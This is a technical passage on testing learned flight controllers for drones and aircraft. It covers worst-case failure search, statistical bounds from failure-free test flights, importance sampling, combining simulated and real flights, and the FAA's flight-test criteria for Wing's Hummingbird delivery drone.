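A failure search needs a margin to failure, a number that measures how close each flight came to failing. In the braking example, the margin can be the drone's height above the ground when it stops, with a negative value if stopping would have taken more room than it had. A pass or fail result alone can't guide the search towards failures, because stops at 3 metres and 10 centimetres above the ground both count as passes.

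A drone can fail in several ways, so the tester usually combines several limits. If straying more than 5 metres from the route or tilting more than 60 degrees counts as failure, one possible margin is

$$m = \min\left(1 - \frac{e_{\max}}{5\ \text{m}},\ 1 - \frac{\theta_{\max}}{60^\circ}\right)$$

where $e_{\max}$ is the largest deviation and $\theta_{\max}$ the largest tilt. A flight that strays 2 metres and tilts 45 degrees has a margin of 0.25, set by the tilt.

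The search then simulates some conditions and uses the margins to choose the next ones. A very simple version starts with all seven of the delivery drone's factors at their middle levels, then moves one factor at a time to each end of its range, which takes 14 more flights. The 1-kilogram parcel gives the smallest clearance, 2.3 metres, so the next round keeps that parcel and varies the other six factors. Raising the altitude to 2,000 metres reduces the clearance to 1 metre. In the following round, raising the temperature to 35 °C produces the crash. The whole search takes at most 37 flights, compared with at least 125 for the three-way array.

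The search succeeds because each of the three factors reduces the clearance on its own. If the clearance stayed the same until all three came together, the search would have no trend to follow. It could also stop at a condition worse than its neighbours but not the worst in the domain. Global search methods reduce that risk. A genetic algorithm keeps a group of conditions, combines the worst ones and adds random changes. Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a move to safer conditions, especially early on, so it can leave a local worst case and find a more serious one.

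Random gusts complicate the comparison, because two flights in the same conditions can have different margins. The tester can give every candidate the same gusts, which makes the comparison fairer but makes the result depend on those gusts. The tester can instead average the margins over several flights, which requires more flights.

When the search finds an apparent failure, the tester first repeats the flight with the same random seed to check that the failure is reproducible. The tester then tries new seeds to see whether it depends on one unusual gust, and nearby conditions to see how far it extends. A smaller simulation time step or a second simulator can reveal a numerical error. If the failure persists through these checks, the tester can approach the condition gradually with a real drone, in this case by first testing the stop high above the ground.

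The tester also needs to group failures by cause. Forty crashes in forty different winds may all result from the same late braking. Grouping them by wind speed would hide that, but comparing the thrust, height and commands just before each crash would reveal it.

### Clearing flight control laws

Aerospace engineers developed many of these methods for classical controllers. *Flight control law clearance using optimization-based worst-case search* (Joos, 2009) describes clearance as checking that a set of criteria stays within limits for all admissible aircraft parameters, pilot inputs and flight conditions. Engineers traditionally check a grid of points, often using only the highest and lowest value of each uncertain parameter.

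In *Optimisation-Based Clearance*, Varga compared a grid with search on a simulated aircraft at eight flight conditions and up to 51 angles of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). The margin was the signed distance from the edge of a region of poor stability, and a condition with a negative margin was not cleared. With five or six uncertain parameters, the grid and the search rejected almost the same conditions. The grid was faster with five parameters, and the best search methods were slightly faster with six.

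Of the two methods, only search was practical once Varga included the full set of uncertain parameters. For one control loop, the search took about 15 hours and found many more conditions that failed. Varga estimated that a full grid would have taken nearly five months, about 500 times as long as the smaller grid. The extra failures came from including more parameters, so they don't show that search finds more failures than a grid when both cover the same parameters.

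Forssell and Hydén compare methods more directly in *Flight Control System Validation Using Global Nonlinear Optimisation Algorithms*. They tested a system that limits a simulated fighter's angle of attack and load factor, which is lift divided by weight. Each 15-second simulation applied a demanding sequence of stick movements that Saab had developed for the Gripen fighter. The table gives the highest angle of attack each method found.

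| Parameters varied | Grid | Simulated annealing |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and altitude only | 22.5° in 30 runs | 22.9° in 317 runs |
| Seven | 30.1° in 2,160 runs | 33.2° in 392 runs |
| Sixteen | Not attempted | 38.0° in 716 runs |

With seven parameters, simulated annealing found a worse case than the grid did, using less than a fifth as many runs. That case was at Mach 0.446 and an altitude of 2,170 metres, between the grid's speeds of Mach 0.4 and 0.5 and its altitudes of 2,000 and 3,000 metres. A genetic algorithm reached almost the same result, 33.3 degrees, in 737 runs. A finer grid might also have found the worse case, but it would have needed more runs. With two parameters, the grid came within half a degree of the search result using a tenth as many runs, so search isn't always worthwhile.

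The sixteen-parameter result depended heavily on a Mach number sensor error that the smaller tests had left out. This is a good reason to include sensor errors among the factors when testing a learned controller, even when the operating domain lists only weather and payload.

The European research project COFCLUO developed two kinds of clearance methods. The first kind searches for violations by running the full simulation, and any violation it finds is certain to be a point that isn't cleared, according to the *Final Report Summary* published by CORDIS, the EU's research information service. The project also developed a global search strategy designed to detect worst cases with a chosen level of confidence. The second kind, described in TRIMIS's *Clearance flight control laws using optimisation*, uses simplified mathematical models and can confirm clearance with certainty. Both results are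 certain only for the model used. To apply the second kind of method to a learned controller, an engineer would first have to express the neural network in a form the method can handle.

### Searching over gusts and stick movements

The searches so far choose conditions that stay fixed throughout a flight, but gusts and pilot commands change over time, and their order matters. Menon, Bates and Postlethwaite (2005) searched for the worst pilot inputs and the worst aircraft parameters together, and found that it was important to include uncertainty about the aircraft. A search over inputs that change over time grows quickly, because every moment of the flight adds another choice.

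In *Counter Optimization-Based Testing of Flight Envelope Protections in a Fly-By-Wire Control Law*, Braun, Steffensen and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning for this purpose. They tested a classical control law that was supposed to keep a turboprop aircraft's load factor below 7.0. A neural network acted as an opponent. Every half second for 8 seconds, it chose one of three stick positions and one of three changes in vertical wind, which allows about $1.9 \times 10^{15}$ sequences. The training reward was the highest load factor reached.

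The researchers also subtracted points if the aircraft exceeded its maximum speed of 280 knots or if a speed protection was still active at the end. Without the second penalty, the network could have dived until the aircraft was almost at the speed limit, pulled up at the last moment and left the aircraft about to exceed the limit.

The control law's designers guessed that the worst case would be a dive, a sharp pull on the stick, then a gust from below as the load factor reached its limit. This produced a load factor of 9.3. The trained network's scenario also used a dive and a pull, but it added a gust from above just after the pull began, then reversed it. The load factor reached 9.6. Braun and colleagues believe the first gust made the controller build up a correction that later added to the second gust's effect.

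Both results exceeded the protected limit but stayed below 10.5, the aircraft's ultimate load factor. The improvement over the designers' guess was small, but its cause was useful to know because the designers had not predicted it. Braun and colleagues say their method is not guaranteed to find the worst case. Every episode began from the same flight condition, and the stick could only be fully forward, centred or fully back. According to *Flight control law clearance using worst case inputs*, the worst input for a linear system can include intermediate values when its motion has limits. The search might therefore have found a higher load factor if it had allowed more stick positions.

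Searching only for the most severe outcome has another weakness: with extreme enough gusts, almost any drone will crash. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely sequence that causes a failure. In the version by Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, the search receives the reward

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the flight ends in failure} \\ -d & \text{if it ends without one} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

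Here $R_E$ is a fixed bonus, $d$ is how far the flight was from failure at its closest, and $p(x \mid s)$ is the probability density of disturbance $x$ in state $s$. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the densities, so the total reflects how likely the whole sequence is. If gusts follow a bell curve, one gust of three standard deviations lowers the total by 4.5 compared with calm air, while three gusts of one standard deviation lower it by 1.5 altogether. If both sequences crash the drone, the second scores higher in the search.

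The method assumes that disturbances at different moments are independent, but gusts are correlated over time. A tester could avoid this problem by using the search to choose the independent random noise that goes into a Dryden turbulence filter.

The search chooses the random seeds that determine each disturbance and can return to any earlier moment by replaying the same seeds. It builds a tree of these choices, spending more simulations on promising branches while still trying others. Because it doesn't need access to the simulator's internal state, it would suit a learned controller that a developer supplies as a sealed program.

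Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They defined failure as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They searched 100 starting situations, with 2,000 iterations each, found failures in 18, and grouped these by hand. In one group, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the pilot's five-second response delay, so the pilot began climbing from below the other aircraft. In another, a pilot first manoeuvred against the instruction, which the researchers considered unlikely in practice. Someone therefore still has to judge whether the probability model is realistic, even when the search favours likely failures.

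### Increasing one disturbance until the controller fails

AdaptiveQuadBench, a test suite by Zhang and colleagues, has a simpler automatic stress test. The tester chooses one kind of disturbance, such as gusts, payload, external force or loss of rotor thrust. The program then widens that disturbance's range step by step until the success rate falls to a threshold, such as 10 percent, or the disturbance reaches a set maximum.

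Zhang and colleagues tested three classical controllers over 100 trials, increasing gusts from 0 to 5 metres per second in steps of 1. All three succeeded every time, but their position and heading errors grew with the wind. Because the suite's failure limit was 5 metres, the success rate alone would not have shown that the margin was shrinking.

In another test, they raised the maximum payload from zero to twice the drone's own mass. A geometric controller got much worse, while a learned adaptive controller and a classical adaptive one kept high success rates. A controller can have a high success rate and still fail at the heaviest payloads, because the program draws a random payload up to each maximum. If it draws all masses equally often, a controller that always fails in the heaviest tenth of the range could still succeed 90 percent of the time.

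A separate test increases the delay between a command and its effect. On a circular path, the geometric controller remained stable with a delay of 0.06 seconds and became unstable at 0.07. Results like this are easy to compare between controllers, but a 10 percent success rate is far too low a threshold for setting an operating limit. To set one, the tester should stop at the first failure or at a minimum safe margin.

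Increasing one disturbance at a time can also miss failures caused by combinations of conditions, just as one-factor-at-a-time testing can. If a tester increased the delivery drone's payload in standard air at sea level, the braking failure would appear only at about 2.4 kilograms, far above the permitted load. At 2,000 metres and 35 °C, it would appear at 0.95 kilograms. Repeating the stress test from several difficult starting conditions would reveal this difference.

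### What a failure search can't establish

A search that finds no failures doesn't prove that the controller is safe. Lee and colleagues found none in the other 82 situations they searched, and could not tell whether no failure was possible or the algorithm had missed one. Forssell and Hydén say that no global search algorithm can guarantee that its result is the worst case. A report of a search that finds no failures should therefore state the factors, ranges, failure definition, search method and number of simulations. It helps to plant a known failure, such as the late braking, and check that the search finds it.

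The number of failures a search finds doesn't show how often a controller fails. Lee and colleagues searched for failures and found them in 18 percent of their starting situations. They also cite a test of a later version of ACAS X in nearly 6 million simulated encounters, where the probability of a near collision was about 0.017 percent, roughly a thousand times lower. The numbers differ mainly because the first is the share of starting situations where a search found a failure, while the second is the chance of a near collision in a simulated encounter. Estimating a failure rate requires test flights sampled in proportion to expected use, or a correction for how the search chose them.

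Developers who repair only the failures a search finds can overfit the controller to that search. Suppose the delivery drone's developers add the failing condition to training, and the policy learns to start braking at 5.5 metres in that condition. The drone now stops with 20 centimetres to spare, and the same search finds no failure. But if a weak battery reduced thrust by 5 percent, the braking distance would grow to 6.8 metres and the drone would crash again. Battery condition was not among the seven factors, so searching them further would not reveal this failure.

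A better repair would make the braking height depend on the thrust available. The new policy then needs testing in fresh scenarios and, ideally, with a different search method. Lee and colleagues' differential version of adaptive stress testing can also help, by running the old and new controllers side by side and looking for likely sequences of events in which only the new one fails. This is especially useful for a neural network, because retraining it to brake earlier on a hot mountain can also change how it flies at sea level.

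## How much a clean test record proves

A drone that completes 50 test flights without crashing may still crash fairly often. The clean record rules out high crash rates, and a short calculation gives the highest rate that is still plausible.

### Fifty flights without a crash

If flights are independent and each has the same probability $p$ of crashing, the probability that $n$ flights all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. With a true crash rate of 10 percent, only about one in 200 sets of 50 flights would be free of crashes, so a tester who sees 50 clean flights can reasonably dismiss that rate. The tester can't dismiss a rate of 2 percent, because 36 percent of such sets would then be clean.

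The usual convention is to dismiss any rate at which the clean record would have had less than a 5 percent chance. Solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives the 95 percent upper bound:

$$p_{95} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small.

| Flights, all without a crash | Upper bound on the crash rate |
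|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

By this measure, the five outdoor flights that Coursey and colleagues made with their octorotor are compatible with a crash rate as high as 45 percent. So few flights provide little evidence about crashes, though this is no criticism of the experiment, which measured deviation from a route.

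One crash in 50 flights raises the upper bound on the crash rate from 5.8 to 9.1 percent. *CORE-RL* (2026), which proposes a way to certify learned policies, uses the Clopper–Pearson method to calculate an exact bound for any number of failures. It warns against the more familiar method of adding a margin based on the standard error, $\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$, where $\hat{p}$ is the observed crash rate and $n$ is the number of flights. When no flight has crashed, $\hat{p}$ and the margin are both zero, so the drone appears never to crash.

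A tester can also use the record to estimate the probability that the controller is good enough. In *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, Jiang and Yang (2026) do this for learned controllers that land a simple simulated aircraft. They point out that 10 safe landings out of 10 and 200 out of 200 give the same success rate but very different confidence. If every success rate is equally plausible before the test, the chance that the true rate exceeds 95 percent is 43 percent after 10 clean landings and over 99.99 percent after 200. Their method uses such probabilities to decide whether to approve the controller, reject it or keep testing.

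Both calculations require flights of one unchanged policy in conditions that match the intended use. These flights must also not have been used to select the policy, since the best of many candidates often has a clean record partly because of luck.

### Why testing can't reach very low failure rates

When flights vary in length, a failure rate per hour, $\lambda$, is easier to work with. If the rate is constant, the chance of no failure in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$, and setting this to 0.05 gives $T \approx 3/\lambda$. Demonstrating a rate of one failure per million hours therefore takes about three million failure-free hours. One drone flying without a break would need 342 years, and a hundred would need more than three. A single failure during the test would raise the requirement to 4.7 million hours.

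Butler and Finelli made this argument about conventional software at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. A tester running one copy would wait more than a million years on average to see a failure, and a tester running 10,000 copies would wait 114 years. The argument depends only on counting failures, so it applies equally to a neural network.

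Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, put the point another way. If a tester starts with no knowledge of the failure rate and sees $t_0$ hours without a failure, the chance of at least $t$ more is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is even, and the chance of another 10,000 is about one in eleven. A tester with good prior reasons to trust the system can claim more, but Littlewood and Strigini show that most of the confidence then comes from those reasons. A tester who believes, after only 1,000 hours of testing, that the median time to the next failure is a million hours must have more or less believed it before the test.

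Finding and fixing faults doesn't remove this limit on what testing can show. In one set of failure data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was about 70 times. Faults that cause frequent failures turn up early. The remaining ones take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. A repair can also introduce a new fault. This is a particular worry for a learned controller, because retraining may change every weight in the network, which would make the earlier clean flights evidence about a different policy.

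Another idea is to run three controllers and let them vote. If each failed independently once in a million steps, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion steps. But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which 27 separately written versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. We have even less reason to expect independent failures from three policies trained in the same simulator, since they were all trained with the same simulator errors.

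A thousand computers, each simulating flight at a hundred times real speed, could finish three million hours of flight in just over a day. In a retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that this much testing is now feasible, but they say the doubt then shifts to the test equipment and the program that judges whether each run passed. They also deny having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, since that depends on the system and the budget. In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop says that prior testing still can't, in practice, show a low enough failure rate for avionics.

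### Flights that share a policy, a day or a wind

The 5.8 percent bound assumes 50 independent flights. A researcher might instead train five policies that differ only in their random seed and fly each one ten times, as Huang did for every combination of training and test wind in *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control*. If one seed produces a weak policy, all ten of its flights are riskier, so ten flights of one policy provide less evidence about the training method than one flight from each of ten policies.

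A standard correction uses the correlation $\rho$ between the outcomes of flights with the same seed. For $n$ flights with $m$ per seed, the effective number of independent flights is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With an assumed correlation of 0.3, the 50 flights provide as much evidence as about 13.5 independent flights (50/3.7). The upper bound on the crash rate then rises from 5.8 percent to about 20 percent.

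That figure is a rule of thumb, because the formula describes the uncertainty of an average, not the chance of a perfectly clean record. If the policies' crash rates follow a beta distribution, a common model for rates that vary, the bound is about 13 percent. The 0.3 is also a guess, and a clean record can't improve it, because without crashes nobody can see whether they cluster by seed. Large differences in tracking error between the policies would at least be a warning that they might.

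More flights with the same five policies add little evidence. Flying each policy 100 times, 500 flights in all, would still count as only 16 independent flights, while flying 50 policies once each would count as 50. If a company intends to sell only one of the five, just ten of the flights tested its product, and they leave an upper bound of 26 percent on its failure rate.

Huang calculates the standard error of each crash rate as though all 50 flights were independent, so the standard errors are probably too small. Huang partly guards against this by treating any difference no larger than the spread between seeds as no difference.

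Days can replace seeds in the formula. Ten flights on one afternoon share the same air density, general weather and sensor calibration, and often the same batteries. If the controller fails only in gusty air, ten successes on one calm afternoon can provide little more evidence than a single success.

Simulations that replay recorded wind have the same problem. Huang estimates that the ten-minute large-eddy recording contains about 165 independent samples of turbulence near the hover height. Replaying it from random starting points can generate any number of flights, but they all draw on those 165 samples. The two halves of an earlier five-minute recording differed by up to about 40 percent at the heights flown, so it was too short even for stable statistics. Doubling the length reduced the difference to about 5 percent, but even the longer recording would probably not include a gust that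 occurs once a day.

### An average depends on the weather mix

Suppose a drone crashes in 0.1 percent of flights in calm air and 10 percent of flights in strong wind. If 2 percent of the test flights have strong wind, the expected crash rate is

$$0.98 \times 0.1\% + 0.02 \times 10\% \approx 0.3\%$$

If customers meet strong wind on 20 percent of their flights, they can expect the same drone and policy to have a crash rate of 2.1 percent, seven times as high.

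The remedy is to report each group of conditions separately. A test of 1,000 flights might give these results:

| Conditions | Flights | Crashes | Crash rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 980 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Strong wind | 20 | 2 | 10% | 28% |

A customer can then reweight the results by multiplying each group's crash rate by the share of flights expected in that group and adding the products. If 20 percent of flights are in strong wind, this again gives 2.1 percent. The table also shows how weak that figure is, because nearly all of it comes from 20 flights.

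A tester who expected this could have flown about 700 of the 1,000 flights in strong wind and 300 in calm air. With these crash rates, that split would have reduced the standard error of the reweighted rate to about a fifth. The raw average would have looked alarming, at around 7 percent, which is another reason not to use it.

Reweighting assumes that the test flights in each group resemble future flights in that group. A "strong wind" group may contain steady sea breezes in the tests but turbulence behind buildings in service. Finer groups reduce this risk but leave fewer test flights in each.

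Reweighting test results can't show the crash rate for a group with no test flights. Suppose 5 percent of future flights will combine strong wind with thin mountain air, a combination nobody tested. Their crash rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, so they could add from 0 to 5 percentage points to the overall crash rate. Using the sea-level crash rate for these flights would assume that thin air makes no difference, which is probably wrong for a heavily loaded drone. The manufacturer can test the combination, prohibit it or defend the assumption on other grounds.

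### Testing the dangerous conditions more often

Importance sampling applies the same arithmetic to rare failures. The tester deliberately samples dangerous conditions far more often than they occur, then reduces the weight of each result to match. The weight of a condition $x$ is

$$w(x) = \frac{\mu_n(x)}{\mu_p(x)}$$

where $\mu_n$ is its probability in normal operation and $\mu_p$ its probability in the test. Averaged over many flights, the weights exactly cancel the extra sampling, so the estimate is correct on average.

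The delivery drone that braked too late crashed only with a full parcel in hot, thin air, a combination that occurred on one flight in 20,000. Suppose the tester simulates a thousand flights, half with that combination and half drawn from normal use. About 500 flights crash, and each gets a weight of about 1/10,000 because the combination is about 10,000 times as common in the test as in normal use. The estimated crash rate is $500 \times \tfrac{1}{10{,}000} \div 1{,}000$, or one in 20,000, which matches the true rate.

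The tester first has to know which conditions are likely to cause failures. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) uses simulation to find them. A program fits a statistical model to the results so far and chooses new tests, some near the suspected boundary between passes and failures and some at random. The tester then draws some samples from the suspected failure region and the rest from normal conditions, as in the example. Sampling only the suspected region would miss any failures elsewhere, and the estimated failure rate would be too low without any sign of a problem.

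Dietrich and colleagues also derive an upper bound that holds for a limited number of samples:

$$\bar{Z} + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat{V}\ln(2/\beta)}{N}} + \frac{7\,W\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)}$$

$\bar{Z}$ is the weighted average, $\hat{V}$ the variance of the weighted results, $N$ the number of flights, $W$ the largest possible weight and $1-\beta$ the confidence. For the thousand drone flights, $W$ is 2 and the 95 percent bound is 1.7 percent, much worse than the 0.3 percent that a thousand clean flights in normal use would give. Almost all of the 1.7 percent comes from the last term, which allows for an undiscovered failure with a large weight. Here, the formula gives a tighter bound than ordinary sampling only after about two million flights. The estimate is therefore extremely precise if the tester has found every dangerous region, but a guarantee that allows for missing one still needs a great many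 flights.

The method requires independent samples and a known probability for each condition, both in normal use and in the test. If temperatures of 35 °C are twice as common as in the weather records, the true crash rate is about double the estimate. The method is also mainly useful in simulation, because testers can't control outdoor gusts.

### Adding simulated flights to real ones

Suppose a controller has completed 10,000 simulated flights and 50 real ones without a crash. Pooling them gives 10,050 clean flights and an upper bound of 0.03 percent on the crash rate. But this treats a simulated flight as equal to a real one, which ignores the gap between simulation and real flight.

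A more careful method pairs each real flight with a simulation of the same scenario. A real crash can happen either where the simulator also predicts one or where it doesn't, so

$$P(\text{real crash}) \le P(\text{simulated crash}) + P(\text{real crash, no simulated crash})$$

The 10,000 simulated flights make the first term on the right tiny. Only the 50 pairs provide information about the other term, and with no disagreement within any pair, its upper bound is 5.8 percent, the same figure the real flights alone had already given. Simulated flights can't lower the bound on real crashes below what the real flights support without some assumption about the simulator's accuracy.

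Testers sometimes compromise by discounting the simulated flights. If each one counts as a hundredth of a real flight, the total is equivalent to 150 real flights and the bound is 2 percent. But the discount needs its own justification, because the flights don't determine it. Strigini (2025) warns in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that costly analyses claiming that accidents are sufficiently improbable are often wrong.

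Simulation is more useful for tracking error, because testers can measure it on every flight. They can take the average error from many simulated flights and add the average difference between real and simulated errors in the paired flights. For Coursey and colleagues' octorotor on the E-shaped route, the correction would be 0.69 metres. This accounts for bias in the simulator only if the paired flights are a fair sample of the conditions of interest, so four flights in light wind can't provide the correction for a gale.

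### Guarantees for learned policies

Several methods attach a statistical guarantee to a learned policy, and researchers have tried some of them on drones. *PAC-Bayes Control* (2018) trains policies to fly a Parrot Swing drone through obstacles and bounds their average cost in new environments. Training produces a probability distribution $P$ over policies, from which the drone draws one. If the cost lies between 0 and 1, a common form of the bound, which holds with probability $1-\delta$, is

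$$C_{\text{new}} \le C_{\text{train}} + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0) + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}}$$

$C_{\text{train}}$ is the average cost in $N$ training environments, and $P_0$ is a distribution chosen before training. The KL term measures how far training has moved $P$ from $P_0$, so a policy fitted closely to its training environments gets a weaker guarantee. The developer doesn't need to hold out any environments, but the bound is much looser. With 1,000 training environments and 95 percent confidence, it can't fall below 6 percent, while 1,000 clean flights in held-out environments would give a bound of 0.3 percent. Tighter versions of the PAC-Bayes bound narrow the difference.

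The new environments must come from the same distribution as the training environments. *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026), a review, makes the same point about PAC-Bayes bounds in general. *Learning Provably Robust Motion Planners Using Funnel Libraries* (2021) partly relaxes this requirement by covering the worst disturbance within a set range, but it does not cover disturbances outside that range, and the environments must still come from the original distribution.

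*Pick-to-Learn Calibration of an MPC Policy for an Origin-to-Destination Flight Problem* (2026) certifies how far an aircraft flies in random winds. It uses sampled winds to calibrate a policy that plans ahead with a model. For each of 100 distances, it bounds the probability that a flight will be no longer than that distance, and each bound has at most a one-in-ten-million chance of being wrong. All 100 bounds therefore hold together with at least 99.999 percent confidence. This figure accounts for the possibility that the sampled winds are unrepresentative, but not for errors in the wind model.

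Other guarantees come with explicit weather limits. *ScenicProver* (2025) uses simulations to calculate lower bounds on the probability of safe behaviour. In its drone example, the camera-based positioning is rated for horizontal winds up to 6 metres per second and the actuators for crosswinds up to 5. A guarantee that relies on those ratings does not apply in a crosswind of 7 metres per second.

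*Neural Barriers* (2026) reports real flights in which a 38-gram Crazyflie drone had to stay at least a metre from the centre of each obstacle while fans blew air at 7.62 metres per second. A neural network predicted forces missing from the drone's standard model, and the safety controller used conformal prediction to allow for errors in those predictions. This method uses recent errors to set a limit that the next error should stay within, here 90 percent of the time.

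The limit came from at most 120 measurements, covering about one second of flight. Conformal prediction requires past and future errors to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. Errors within one second of flight are unlikely to satisfy this, because a single gust can affect all of them. The 90 percent also applies to individual predictions. At 120 measurements a second, it allows about 12 misses every second, so it is not the chance of completing a flight without a collision.

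*From Uncertain to Safe* (2025) explains that changing conditions can break exchangeability. Weighted conformal prediction corrects for a shift in the mix of conditions, but it needs data from the conditions that have become more common. Adaptive conformal inference doesn't require exchangeability, because it adjusts the limit as errors arrive. However, it only guarantees the share of misses over the long run, so the limit can be too narrow just after the wind changes, which is especially risky for a drone close to an obstacle.

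## What aviation rules require to be tested

Aviation rules usually specify how the finished aircraft must perform and leave the controller's design to the manufacturer. Certification criteria bind the manufacturer that applies for approval. Official guidance describes one acceptable way to meet a requirement, but a manufacturer can propose another. Proposed rules have no legal force until the aviation authority adopts them. Industry standards are voluntary unless an authority makes them part of an approval.

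### Thirteen conditions for a delivery drone

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has set binding flight-test criteria for the Hummingbird, a delivery drone made by Wing Aviation. The FAA published them in the Federal Register as *Airworthiness Criteria*, and they took effect on 12 February 2024. The Hummingbird weighs up to about 6.8 kilograms, takes off vertically and cruises on a fixed wing at up to 35 metres per second. One pilot may supervise up to 20 of them. The criteria apply only to this model, but they follow the durability and reliability testing process that the FAA developed for drones within certain design limits.

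Wing must first describe its intended operations to the FAA, including the weather, the geographic boundaries and the population density below. This description is the drone's operating domain and determines how much testing Wing has to do. The description is confidential, so outsiders can't see what wind speed Wing chose.

The tests must evaluate the entire flight envelope and address at least these conditions:

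- weight and centre of gravity
- density altitude, outside air temperature, wind and weather
- airspeed, flight distance, flight duration and route complexity
- battery capacity and the number of aircraft per pilot
- flight at night, if Wing requests it

Wing must fly its drone in the most adverse combinations of these conditions and on a mix of routes and flight profiles that represents normal service. These are the two kinds of test recommended earlier for the imaginary delivery drone. If the drone carries cargo, the tests must include the most critical combinations of weight and centre of gravity.

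The criteria specify no wind speed, temperature or number of flight hours. Those details belong in the test plan and the means of compliance, a document in which the manufacturer explains how it will meet each requirement. The FAA has to accept this document, and its content depends on the level of reliability Wing proposes to meet. The Air Line Pilots Association suggested a failure rate of one per billion flight hours for some systems, but the FAA declined to set a rate. Flight tests could not have demonstrated the suggested rate, because that would take about three billion hours without a failure.

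### Which combination is the most adverse?

The obvious test for the imaginary delivery drone combines the heaviest parcel, the highest town and the hottest day, and it would reveal the drone's late braking. Another fault could be worst in the opposite conditions. For example, a controller that tends to oscillate is more likely to do so with an empty cargo hold in cold, dense air at sea level.

The worst case may not be at an extreme. When Forssell and Hydén searched the flight conditions of a simulated fighter, they found the highest angle of attack between the points of their grid. The Hummingbird criteria include no method for identifying the most adverse combinations. Testers could search for failures in simulation to find candidates for real flights.

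The criteria also require Wing to demonstrate the drone's performance, stability and control at 5 percent or more above its maximum weight, as a safety margin. The pilots' association considered this margin too small, but the FAA replied that historical data supported 5 percent as a minimum.

When thrust is scarce, a 5 percent increase in weight can greatly lengthen the distance a drone needs to stop. Suppose the imaginary drone's manual limits it to an altitude of 1,500 metres and a temperature of 35 °C. At those limits, it needs 4.1 of the available 5 metres to stop with its full parcel, and 4.9 metres if its total weight is 5 percent higher. It would still pass, but measuring the stopping distance would show that only 0.1 metres remained.

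### What counts as a failure

Wing must complete the durability and reliability tests with no failure that leads to loss of flight, loss of control, loss of containment or an emergency landing outside the operator's recovery area. Loss of flight means the drone can't complete its flight as planned, including the landing. It includes collisions, flying into the ground while under control, and a parachute descent that ends outside the recovery area. Loss of control includes reversed controls, an undue loss of stability and an uncommanded attitude likely to end in a crash.

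Poor tracking alone is not on the list. A drone could fly several metres off its route, as Coursey and colleagues' octorotor did, and still complete the flight. Wing has to show separately that the Hummingbird follows its planned path with acceptable navigation accuracy.

Other tests introduce faults deliberately. The Hummingbird must stay under control and within its permitted area after a probable failure of its propulsion, radio link, satellite positioning, control station or any flight control component without a backup. Each test must take place in the most critical phase of flight, with one pilot supervising the largest permitted number of aircraft. If Wing wants approval to keep flying with degraded propulsion, it must demonstrate that too.

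A separate section covers rain, snow and icing. Because Wing has not requested approval for flight in known icing, it must prohibit such flights and either set limits that prevent accidental entry into icing or show that the drone can detect icing and escape it.

### Starting the count again

After a failure, the FAA decides how many flight hours Wing must repeat based on how much redesign is needed to prevent a recurrence, and it can reset the total to zero. The Small UAV Coalition, an industry group, had asked for a lighter penalty when the manufacturer finds the cause and validates a repair, and for emergency landings at safer sites not to count as failures. The FAA refused to exempt landings outside the sites in the accepted test plan, because the tests measure the system's reliability, not the consequences of a failure.

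Resetting the count doesn't fully protect against lucky passes. Suppose a poor design has a 5 percent chance of completing the required hours without a failure. If the manufacturer could keep restarting the test without improving the design, the chance of at least one clean run would pass 50 percent on the fourteenth attempt.

Once an individual aircraft begins its compliance tests, Wing must include all of that aircraft's flights in the report, so it can't leave out a crash on a windy afternoon. The rule doesn't cover development flights, though, so a company could compare twenty policies beforehand and submit the one that performed best.

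The criteria don't require held-out scenarios or limit how often a company may rehearse the test conditions, though the FAA could address this in the test plan.

### When the software or the aircraft changes

The software section requires Wing to test all software that may affect safe operation, track every change to it throughout its life, and record defects and modifications. The section doesn't distinguish between learned and classical controllers. A neural network's weights affect how the drone flies as much as any other part of its software, so a sensible record would identify the exact set of weights used in each test.

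The text does not specify which flights Wing must repeat after a software update. The general US rules for changes to certified aircraft treat a change as minor only if it has no appreciable effect on reliability, operating characteristics or other aspects of airworthiness. Retraining a flight controller could easily have such an effect, even if the developer meant to correct only one fault, while correcting the pilot's display probably would not.

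If Wing adds another model to its type certificate, the same criteria apply to the new model, provided the FAA finds them appropriate. Results from the first model don't automatically count for the second. That is reasonable, given how much RAPTOR's flights varied with the aircraft, but the FAA and the manufacturer again decide how much new testing is needed.

### Automatic landing and risks of one in a million

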